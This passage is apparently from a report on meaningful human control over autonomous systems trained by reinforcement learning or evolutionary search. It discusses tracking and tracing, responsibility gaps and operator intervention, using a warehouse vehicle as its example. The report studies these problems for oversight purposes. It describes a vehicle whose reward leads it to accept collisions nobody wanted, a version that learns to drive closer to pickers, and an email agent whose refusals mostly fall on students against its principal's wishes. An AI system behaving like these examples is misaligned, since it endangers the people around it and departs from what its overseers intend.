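# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems trained by reinforcement learning or evolutionary computation

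## What is meaningful human control, and what is a learning-based autonomous system?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, remain in control of what autonomous systems do and accountable for it. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it uses its sensors to work in open, changing surroundings without direct human control or supervision. A self-driving car is autonomous in this sense, while a robot arm that repeats one painting movement on a production line is merely automatic. The demand for meaningful human control began in arms control and now extends to cars, surgical robots and industrial machines. It is hardest to meet when the rule a machine follows was produced by a training process rather than written by a person.

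### Where the term comes from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate a month later, in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood credits Article 36's managing partner, Richard Moyes, with coining the phrase.

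Article 36 thought the minister's promise was too weak. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports back to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and this would be legal if the system could be shown to weigh the laws of war properly. A person would still have set the mission, but if that is enough for human control, every conceivable weapon is under human control and the promise rules nothing out. Article 36 therefore asked for human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, a person must start the attack by a positive act, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be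 accountable for the result.

The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person takes part but controls very little. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for United Nations delegates, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. No shot happens without that person, but a wire from the light to the button would do the same job. In a background paper for Article 36 (2016), Moyes later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a button without understanding does not supply that control. Some human control is therefore required, and it must be substantial.

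Moyes conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" could replace "meaningful", and that each would be just as vague until states spelled out what the control consists of. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general and suggests human meaning more than administrative procedure. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without a definition the phrase could end up as "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, had already observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over a weapon system and others meant control over some of its functions.

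The term "meaningful human control" is still used in the weapons debate. It appears in ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a Red Cross statement made on 18 November, days before Jurist's news report *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). However, the UN expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

The main step in extending meaningful human control beyond the military came from two philosophers at Delft. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) presents a general theory meant to cover self-driving cars as well as weapons. The theory has two conditions. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands both the system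 and their own responsibility. The two philosophers aimed to prevent responsibility gaps, in which someone should answer for a harm but no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists later work on truck platoons, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) see no serious problem of responsibility in ordinary robot-assisted surgery, where the surgeon's hands guide the instruments throughout. The problem arises when a robot plans and sews a row of stitches itself, as an experimental system called STAR had done on the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. They also accept that in some emergencies a patient's interest may justify giving up meaningful control.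 For partly automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of driving with drivers' own reports of how much control they had.

The laws of war already recognise an attack as a unit, and a commander can deliberate about one. A vehicle corrects its steering many times a second, too often for anyone to deliberate about each correction. Anyone who applies the term "meaningful human control" to vehicles or robots therefore has to specify whether people are supposed to control the single movement, the trip, the rules of the site, or the process that led the machine to behave as it does.

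### In, on and off the loop

Military writers classify autonomous systems by the human's role in the chain from sensing to acting. A person is in the loop if the system acts only on that person's command, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it. A person is off the loop (also called "out of the loop") if nobody can guide or stop the system once it is running.

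Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, shows that these categories are rough. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot, as then configured, detected people in the border zone but fired only when a soldier gave the order, so the soldier was fully in the loop. The American C-RAM gun system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and its operator had about half a second to veto a shot. That operator is formally on the loop, but Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that it might as well be absent.

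The label can mislead in the other direction too. Some artillery shells use sensors to search the ground below for a signal such as the heat of an engine, then strike the first object that matches. The commander cannot intervene after launch, even if the engine belongs to a tractor or a school bus. But the commander did choose a small area and a short period, with some knowledge of what was there. Article 36 generalized from such cases that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make the outcome less predictable and so reduce control. Setting limits on place and time beforehand is therefore a form of control, though it is disputed whether such limits can ever be enough without a person on the loop.

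### Reinforcement learning

An engineer could write rules by hand for a vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work. One rule might be that the vehicle must stop whenever its scanner detects an object less than two metres ahead. Anyone can read that rule and object to it. In a learning-based system, the engineer instead sets a numerical goal and lets a computer search for behaviour that scores well.

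Reinforcement learning is one way of searching. The vehicle's state *s* at each moment consists of its position, speed and load, and the positions and movements of everything around it. Its sensors report only part of this state and do not detect, for example, a person behind a rack. The controller picks an action *a*, such as a change of speed or direction. The state then changes, and the learner receives a reward *r*, a number the designers have chosen to represent what they want. The policy π is the rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action in that state. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights.

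Training looks for weights that make the expected sum of rewards over time as large as possible:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The network begins with random weights, so the vehicle at first drives into racks. The algorithm compares the result of each action with its earlier estimate and adjusts the weights so that actions with better results become more probable. Training can take millions of steps, so engineers do most of it in simulation, which runs faster than real time and without risk of injury, before copying the network into a real machine.

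The choice of penalty and discount factor can determine how much risk a trained vehicle takes. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 10, touching a person incurs a penalty of 100 and ends the trip, nothing else counts, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step. A cautious route takes 200 steps and carries no risk, so its value is 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.3. A short cut takes 100 steps and carries a one per cent chance of hitting someone halfway. Its value is about 3.6 for the likely delivery minus 0.6 for the possible collision, or 3.0. Successful training will therefore produce a vehicle that takes the short cut and hits a person on about one trip in a hundred. If the designers raise the penalty to 400, the cautious route has the higher value. Nobody explicitly decided that one collision in a hundred trips was acceptable. That followed from the original penalty and the discount factor, and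 the designers may not have worked out what the two implied together.

### Evolutionary computation

Evolutionary computation searches among many candidates at once. Each candidate has a genotype, which is a string of values that encodes a design, and a phenotype, which is the design built from that string. For the warehouse vehicle, the genotype could be the list of the network's weights, and the phenotype would be the resulting controller.

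The computer creates a first population, perhaps two hundred controllers with random weights, and gives each a trial. Each trial yields a fitness, a single score such as pallets delivered minus penalties for near misses. Selection then picks parents, and controllers with higher scores are more likely to be picked. Recombination makes a new genotype from parts of two parents, and mutation changes some of its values at random. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the cycle repeats without anyone needing to understand why one controller scores higher than another.

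Reinforcement learning normally uses rewards given along the way, whereas evolution can work with a single score for a whole trial. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, distinguish scores that measure the workings of a behaviour, such as wheel speed, from scores that measure its effects, such as distance covered. Scoring effects leaves the search freer, so people know less about how the robot will do its task. A score can also steer the search away from a solution. If fitness is closeness to the exit of a maze, robots that run into a dead end beside the exit outscore those that have started on the longer route to it. One response, novelty search, drops the target and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

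### Frozen policies and continuing learning

Training by reinforcement learning or evolutionary computation can end before a system is deployed or continue afterwards. Whether it continues matters more for human control than which method is used.

A frozen policy does not change once it is in use. After a thousand days, the network in the vehicle is still identical to the one the engineers tested, so their test results still apply to it. Investigators can load the same network after an accident and replay the recorded sensor data, and a correction made once applies to every copy. However, a frozen policy can still be hard to understand, and it can fail when the warehouse changes.

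If a system keeps learning during use, its weights keep changing, so a test result describes an earlier version of the system. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, nobody can precisely predict such a system's behaviour over time, partly because it learns from its interactions in an open world. Researchers in evolutionary robotics similarly distinguish between offline evolution, which takes place in simulation, and online evolution, which takes place on the robots as they work. Silva and colleagues report that offline evolution is the usual choice because it is typically faster and spares the robots wear and damage.

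As a middle course, a maker can collect data from the site, retrain the policy elsewhere, test it and install the new version, say, once a month. Each version is frozen while it runs, and somebody has to approve each replacement.

### A warehouse vehicle in three versions

This report uses the pallet vehicle as a recurring example. It moves loads of up to a tonne through aisles where people pick goods on foot. A manufacturer supplies it, a site manager decides where and when it may drive, and a shift supervisor watches a screen and has a stop button.

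Version A uses a policy that the manufacturer trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and then froze. To call the vehicle controlled, one would have to show that the tests resembled this warehouse closely enough, and that the vehicle gives way for the reasons people there care about, even where its reward only roughly approximated them. Somebody would have to know what the vehicle cannot do and accept responsibility for deploying it anyway. The supervisor would also have to be able to stop it in time, or limits on its speed, location and operating hours would have to compensate for the supervisor's inability to do so.

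Version B ships with the same policy but keeps learning on site. Everything required of A would have to hold for each later state of the network, including states no engineer has examined. Suppose the pickers get into the habit of stepping aside early. Driving close to them then saves time and brings no penalty, so further learning will favour driving closer. The pickers have in effect helped to train the vehicle to do this, though no one instructed it to. For B, one would want to know how far its behaviour can change before a person notices, who may approve the change, and whether the site can go back to an earlier policy.

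Version C is a fleet of twenty vehicles whose controllers come from evolutionary search, which begins in simulation. The operator can then freeze the best controllers, which puts C in much the same position as A, or let the vehicles vary and exchange controllers during their shifts. In the second case, mutation and recombination regularly produce offspring worse than their parents, and a poor controller is detected when it drives badly. One would have to show that even the worst offspring can do no serious harm on its first run among people. Testing vehicles singly would not suffice, because a controller may score well only because of how the other nineteen behave. Stopping one vehicle might not be enough either, because others may have inherited the fault by the time the supervisor sees it, and someone would have to be able to find them.

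## What do the conditions of tracking and tracing require?

If a warehouse vehicle injures a picker, people will want to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible when a machine has learned its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing, are partly a response to that argument.

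### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. People hold the operator responsible for what a machine does while it works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual separates the two cases, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do and so has control of the machine. This applies even to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

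Sometimes nobody has enough control. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss. His argument is that learning machines will make such cases common:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires her to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose otherwise.
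2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, and its surroundings shape those changes.
3. Its programmer, maker and operator therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. None of them has enough control over that behaviour, so it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible for it.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. It will therefore face harms for which nobody is responsible.

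In one of his cases, a group of lifts in an office tower uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the algorithm will eventually approach the shortest possible average wait, but can't predict from that proof what the lifts will do on a given morning.

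The amount of control a programmer loses depends on the technique. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only try inputs and watch the outputs. Reinforcement learning, as Matthias describes it, also removes the boundary between training and use. The system keeps experimenting during use, so errors are "unavoidable features of any reinforcement learning system", and its creator has to permit them. With a genetic algorithm, the designer still chooses the symbols that make up a genotype and their meanings. The designer loses even this control in genetic programming, where the search produces a whole computer program.

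This description of reinforcement learning fits version B of the warehouse vehicle much better than version A, which does not experiment among the pickers. Only the argument's point about neural networks still applies to version A, namely that the maker knows the policy solely through its behaviour in tests.

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, dispute the first step. They agree that makers often cannot predict what a learning robot will do, but deny that every kind of responsibility requires control. Parents who supervise a child badly may be held responsible for damage the child does, and pet owners are in a similar position. Producers bear some costs because they take the profits. Legal systems could extend such rules to learning robots once they have decided which damages society can tolerate and how to distribute compensation.

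This reply would get an injured picker's medical bills paid, but it does not show that anyone controlled the vehicle. Marino and Tamburrini themselves say that the alleged gap concerns moral responsibility only. Closing that gap requires an account of how a person can control, in the morally relevant sense, a machine whose movements she does not choose.

### From guidance control to the two conditions

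Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for an account of meaningful human control in the philosophy of free will. They draw on the compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Compatibilists don't believe responsibility depends on a special human power to escape causes, so they have no reason to think that a person loses it just by handing a decision to a machine.

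Tracking and tracing are modelled on the theory of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998), who call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the decision process behind it is responsive to reasons and is her own. The process is responsive if, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who knows she ought to help someone in the street but cannot make herself go out lacks this responsiveness. A brainwashed person may respond well to reasons but still lack guidance control, because the process behind her actions is not her own.

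A person can own a decision without being able to predict its result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She cannot know how it will land, but she knowingly chose a random method and cannot blame the coin for the result.

They then treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people decide and act. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into the tracking condition and ownership into the tracing condition.

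To make tracking precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge (1981). Nozick wanted to separate knowledge from a belief that happens to be true. Suppose a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final for a moment, and rain interrupts the match. The broadcaster fills the time with last year's final between the same two players, the viewer watches Federer win that one, and later Federer also wins the real match. The viewer's belief that Federer is champion is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost. Nozick therefore adds two subjunctive conditionals, statements about what would happen if the facts were one way or the other:

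- If P were false, the person would not believe P.
- If P were true, the person would believe P.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with a machine that reports whether children are present at a military target. To track the facts, the machine must report children if there are any and not report them if there are none. It must also respond to the reasons of the people who use it, so that if those reasons changed, its behaviour would change too.

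Tracking requires that a decision-making system "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices and layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.

Tracing requires the system's actions and states to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding on the part of one or more" of the people who design it or interact with it. At least one person involved in its design, programming, operation or deployment must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and its possible effects in the world. That person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that "others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of those effects and their own role.

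The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engineers of the warehouse vehicle know it detects crouching people badly, but assume the customer will deal with it. The site manager accepts responsibility for the vehicle, but believes from reading the brochure that it detects everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar military case involving programmers and commanders, and conclude that it contains a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

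### Good results without tracking

A system can perform well and still fail to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from image recognition, in which a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies labels new photographs without error. However, most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier has learned to detect snow. The fault becomes apparent only when someone considers a husky in snow, which the classifier would label a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to label them correctly against many backgrounds, including ones that the test pictures lacked.

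A driving policy can have the same defect. If every simulated picker in the vehicle's training wore a yellow vest, the vehicle may have learned to give way to vests rather than to people. If all the staff wear vests, this defect will not show up until someone without one, such as an electrician, walks in.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that each purpose needs a reasonable threshold of reliability, but they do not propose one. They accept that statistical methods can qualify, and they do not require the right response in every imaginable case, which no machine gives. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, finds it unclear whether their account allows for degrees of control. In his own version for scientific research, control increases as the two conditions are more fully met.

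Reliability also depends on what the people who work with a machine know. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high still tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that nobody has told.

The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The relevant people may be operators, designers or legislators, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to decide this case by case. They think a self-driving car should always follow the traffic rules and should sometimes follow unwritten conventions among road users, but perhaps not its driver's personal habits. In the warehouse, the site manager may want speed, the pickers may want two metres of space, and the safety inspector may want the vehicle to obey written rules. Someone has to decide which of these the vehicle should respond to before anyone can test it for tracking.

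Finally, a system can satisfy both conditions and still serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, which goes as she planned. They conclude that the weapon is responsive to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and that the attack traces back to her. She is clearly culpable because the weapon was under meaningful human control, but that control does not protect her victims.

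### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

The verdict on the commander depends on what counts as a reason. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, pointed out that the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. A woman who takes an umbrella because she expects rain has a motivating reason, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it.

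Veluwenkamp argues that tracking concerns normative reasons, whereas other writers had mostly explained it in terms of intentions, plans and other things close to motivating reasons. The condition derives from the work of Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain why an addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a desire for the drug and a belief about how to get it, but cannot act on the good reasons for stopping. Control must therefore consist in responsiveness to normative reasons, and the machine must track them too if the theory of meaningful human control takes its credibility from theories of this kind.

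This seems right as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza. But if a machine must track normative reasons, the commander's weapon no longer satisfies the condition, because there was no good reason for the unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to withdraw their verdict on it, and "under meaningful human control" would come closer to meaning "behaves as it should".

In reinforcement learning, the difference appears in the reward, because a policy that scores well responds, at best, to the designers' motivating reasons. It can fail to do even that, as when the warehouse vehicle with too small a collision penalty responded perfectly to its reward and took a risk that nobody had wanted. A better penalty would bring its behaviour into line with the designers' wishes, but training cannot settle whether those wishes are the right ones.

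Veluwenkamp also found a difficulty with using tracking to identify who is responsible. Some advocates of tracking do this by holding a driver responsible for what a car does if the car responds to the driver's intentions. But according to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else. If preventing suffering is a reason for the operator to avoid a collision, it is equally a reason for the designer. We therefore cannot identify the operator as the person responsible from the fact that the machine tracks such reasons.

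Veluwenkamp considers three responses. The first is to deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, which would put the theory at odds with much of ethics. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's work. He prefers the third, in which tracing alone determines who is responsible and tracking only describes how the machine should behave. This separates the two conditions clearly, but tracing alone must then answer Matthias's objection.

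### What must a training team foresee?

Theorists of responsibility have long used tracing to explain why people can be responsible for harm they do while they lack control. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when she hits someone. She is still responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive afterwards and might cause a serious accident. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, her responsibility could not be traced to such a choice.

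Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to several. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that it will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he could not have discovered a defect, responsibility may pass to the system's designers or maintainers, who also have a duty to make such checks possible.

For a learned policy, the earlier moments are training and the decision to deploy. The drunk driver could foresee harm when she drank, but it is less clear whether a training team must be able to foresee the particular act or only the kind of risk.

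Matthias's argument makes responsibility depend on foresight of the particular act. He grants in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive system without proper warnings, but he calls this a different point from responsibility for what the lifts did to the executive. He also does not think statistics help to decide who is responsible, because even if 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their optimum, a particular lift could still make an error.

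The philosopher David Shoemaker arrives at a similar requirement from a theory of answerability, the duty to give one's reasons when someone demands them. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), Shoemaker thinks a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against her conduct in the situation at hand. She had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable.

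Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote that paper, defends the other answer. He distinguishes the opportunity to react in the situation from the earlier opportunity to take precautions against a type of harm. A person who takes precautions is already responding to the reasons against the harm, even if she cannot foresee the specific occasion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording also supports this answer, since tracing requires an understanding of capabilities and possible effects, which people can have without predicting single events.

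The drunk driver is good evidence for this second answer. When she drinks, she does not know which street she will be on or whom she will hit, and nobody would accept that as an excuse. The same applies to a team that sets the collision penalty too low. With a simple calculation, they could have predicted about one collision in a hundred trips, though not on which trip. Matthias could hold the team responsible for releasing the vehicle, but not for the collisions. That is hard to defend, because the collisions are the reason the release was wrong.

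However, the kind of risk cannot be too general. "The vehicle may hit someone" is true of every vehicle and doesn't help the team choose precautions. The team could take several precautions if it foresaw that the vehicle may pass close to people because its reward favours speed and does not penalise closeness. It seems that a training team can foresee risks in roughly this much detail, and that this is enough to make it responsible for what it neglects.

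The comparison with the drunk driver does not hold for a team that trains a vehicle carefully, tests it thoroughly and reports its limits. Driving drunk is wrong even if no one is hurt, but such a team has done nothing wrong. If its vehicle still injures someone, there is no earlier fault on which to base blame.

### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept this result but deny that it amounts to a responsibility gap. On their view, no one is to blame for some harms caused by autonomous machines. For others, blame is appropriate but indirect, and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators.

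In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) say that a responsibility gap would exist if a machine did something for which blame is fitting and no human could be blamed. They deny that such gaps exist, and think that others have found them by overlooking one of two possibilities. Either the harm was an accident, and blame is not fitting, or somebody could have prevented it earlier, as the driver could have while she was sober.

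The real problem, in their view, is a control gap. A moral agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine that acts without supervision has causal control over what happens, but it lacks this moral control and may not even imitate it well enough. The gap exposes people to unacceptable risk whether or not anyone is to blame, so there is a duty to close it. Meaningful human control is one way to close it, along with safety engineering, social control and, in principle, machines that are moral agents themselves.

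This shifts attention from the aftermath of an accident to its prevention, as a warehouse operator would want, but it also requires a standard of acceptable risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) had made a similar proposal, comparing learning machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable because everybody took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, had already objected that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people disagree about what it means for learning systems, though they agree that some blameless harms are acceptable. The objection applies equally to control gaps, because nobody can say whether version B has one until someone sets the standard.

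Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think that the debate has focused too much on blame. The gap Matthias described is one of culpability, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. They distinguish it from a gap in moral accountability, in which people cannot explain their decisions to one another. A doctor has this problem if she cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its conclusion. Public accountability suffers when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for instance because a private contractor will not disclose how its software works. A gap in active responsibility can arise before any harm occurs, if engineers or users do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

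These gaps have different causes, and several are older than machine learning. Large bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions over so many people that no one is clearly to blame. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap may leave another open. In the warehouse, an insurer can compensate an injured picker and a court can find the manufacturer at fault, even if no one can tell her why the vehicle turned towards her.

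### Both conditions rebuilt for AI agents

In September 2026, Baum and colleagues tried to restate tracking and tracing for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings when her calendar is full, and each refusal is reasonable. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would never have approved of that pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single decision.

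To track her reasons, the agent therefore has to respond to her broader commitments as well as to what she wants at the moment. Baum and colleagues propose that she write these commitments down beforehand in a "normative agenda". It contains the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations the agent should weigh and when it must turn to a person. She then inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. The agent tracks the agenda if its behaviour changes when the agenda does.

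For responsibility, they adopt Kiener's idea of strict answerability, where "strict" has its legal sense of "independent of fault". If the agent causes a harm that the research leader's role obliged her to guard against, she owes an explanation even if she did everything right. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the technical mechanism failed to carry out a reasonable agenda, the provider has to answer.

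Baum and colleagues also use roles to reply to Veluwenkamp. Confidentiality may matter to everyone, but it enters the agenda as the duty of a particular member of a particular institution, so the reasons that the agent tracks are hers. The reply works well for one person and her agent, which is the case Baum and colleagues intend it for. In a warehouse, the manufacturer, the site manager and the shift supervisor all have roles that oblige them to protect the pickers, so tracking would connect the vehicle to all three without singling one out. Baum and colleagues would accept that several people may each be fully answerable for one harm, but we could not learn from tracking who is responsible.

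Their proposal is also harder to apply to a controller trained by reinforcement learning than to an agent that takes written instructions. It requires that revisions reach the system quickly, without full retraining each time. If a vehicle's purposes exist only in its reward, the maker must retrain it to change them. An agenda for such a vehicle would have to work largely through separate limits on where, when and how it may drive.

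### The conditions applied to the warehouse vehicle

For version A, whose policy is frozen, tracking requires that the vehicle would stop if someone were standing in the aisle, whatever that person was wearing or carrying, and would drive on if the aisle were empty. A vehicle that never moved would meet only the first condition.

The vehicle must also respond to changes in people's reasons. Suppose a school class visits one afternoon, and the site manager has good reason to want the vehicle to drive more slowly and keep further away. The network receives no information about school visits, so its policy will not adapt. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the whole arrangement of people and devices, and they allow the surroundings to help satisfy it. They suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly,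 the site manager can lower the speed limit for the afternoon or close the aisle to vehicles. Such measures can enable version A to satisfy tracking, even though the network alone could not.

Version A can also satisfy the tracing condition. Because its policy does not change, the manufacturer can investigate the policy's limits, document them and teach them to the site manager. She then knows, for example, that version A does not detect people behind racks, and that others will rightly blame her if she lets it drive fast there. If tracing requires her to foresee only the kind of risk, she does not need to know who will step out from behind a rack, or when.

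Version B may meet both conditions on its first day and later stop meeting them without malfunctioning. As it learns to drive closer to pickers who step aside early, its collision record may stay perfect, just as the wolf classifier's score did. Tests from before delivery cannot show whether the vehicle would still give way to a new picker who does not step aside. If responsiveness has to be demonstrable and verifiable, somebody must repeat the tests after every substantial change.

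Matthias's conclusion is most plausible for a version B whose maker just lets it learn. After some months, nobody may be able to understand what it can do. But the designers could have foreseen this kind of drift towards the pickers, because they knew that the vehicle would learn from the people around it and that its reward penalised contact but not closeness. They could have set a minimum distance that learning could not reduce, or had the site regularly test the vehicle with a stationary dummy. If they took no such precaution, they can be blamed as the drunk driver can. If they took every reasonable precaution and the vehicle still injures someone, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm blameless, while Baum and colleagues would still require those whose role was to guard against it to give an account.

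Besides foresight of the drift, tracing requires a person who is in a position to understand the vehicle's present capabilities. For version B, the manufacturer can ensure this only by limiting the learning to a range of behaviour that its engineers have examined, or by having someone re-examine the vehicle whenever it leaves that range.

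## Must a person be able to step in while the system is running?

Theorists disagree about whether control exercised before a system starts can ever be enough, or whether somebody must also be able to stop the system while it is running. A site manager exercises the first kind of control when she lowers the speed limit and closes an aisle before a shift. Most of the argument concerns weapons, because nobody may be able to intervene for minutes or hours after a missile or drone is launched. The argument applies equally to a vehicle whose supervisor cannot react in time.

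### Accounts centred on the operator

Article 36 wanted an informed operator to control each individual attack. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed this demand in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They required predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a capacity for timely intervention, and accountability for the result. The operator needs to be able to intervene because even accurate information about a target at launch becomes less reliable with every minute of flight, and she can act on what she learns later only if she can call off the attack.

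Horowitz and Scharre also focused on the people who use a weapon, but they did not require that anyone be able to intervene after launch. In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Testing and training must also ensure that operators can control the weapon's use effectively. Wood quotes their remark that armies have had to keep their weapons under control "since the invention of the bow and arrow". Archers cannot call an arrow back, but few people would say that they lack control of their bows.

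An arrow, however, flies for only a few seconds over ground the archer can see. A warehouse vehicle may run for ten hours through aisles that fill and empty all day, so what the site manager knew in the morning soon goes out of date. Her situation is closer than the archer's to the one Roff and Moyes had in mind.

### Rules that fit the level of control to the case

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020), start from three roles that a human controller serves. As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. As an accountability attractor, she meets the legal conditions for being held responsible if the weapon breaks the law. As a moral agency enactor, she ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

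Only the fail-safe actor clearly has to be present while the system runs. A commander can become accountable by launching the weapon. Whether she also acts as a moral agent at that point depends on how much she has decided. If she has picked out one radar station, she has decided to destroy it, but it is less clear that she has decided about each object the weapon hits if she has told it to strike anything that looks like a radar station.

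Amoroso and Tamburrini then consider three general policies. Under boxed autonomy, people fix the targets, area and period beforehand, and the weapon acts alone within those limits. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches and can abort. Under denied autonomy, the weapon may not select and attack targets by itself. None of these policies works in every situation. Boxed autonomy suits a fixed target that planners have studied, but not targets that appear during the mission. Supervision achieves little if events move faster than the supervisor can react or if she simply trusts the machine. Denied autonomy would rule out defences against incoming missiles, which leave no time for a person to approve each shot.

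They therefore propose if-then rules that state what kind of control each combination of task, place and weapon requires. One such rule might be that if a system shoots only at incoming missiles over open sea, a person with a veto is enough. The strictest level of control applies by default because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave, and only an international agreement can create exceptions.

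The same kind of rule would work in a warehouse. If people on foot share an aisle with the vehicle, somebody must be able to stop it, and if the hall is locked and empty, a boundary is enough. Another rule could require stricter control of any vehicle whose policy still changes during use. This approach seems the most practical of the operator-centred accounts, but it leaves many decisions to whoever writes the rules. A rule also protects people only if someone can tell whether its condition holds, for example whether an electrician is working in a hall that is supposed to be empty.

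### Control spread over an organisation

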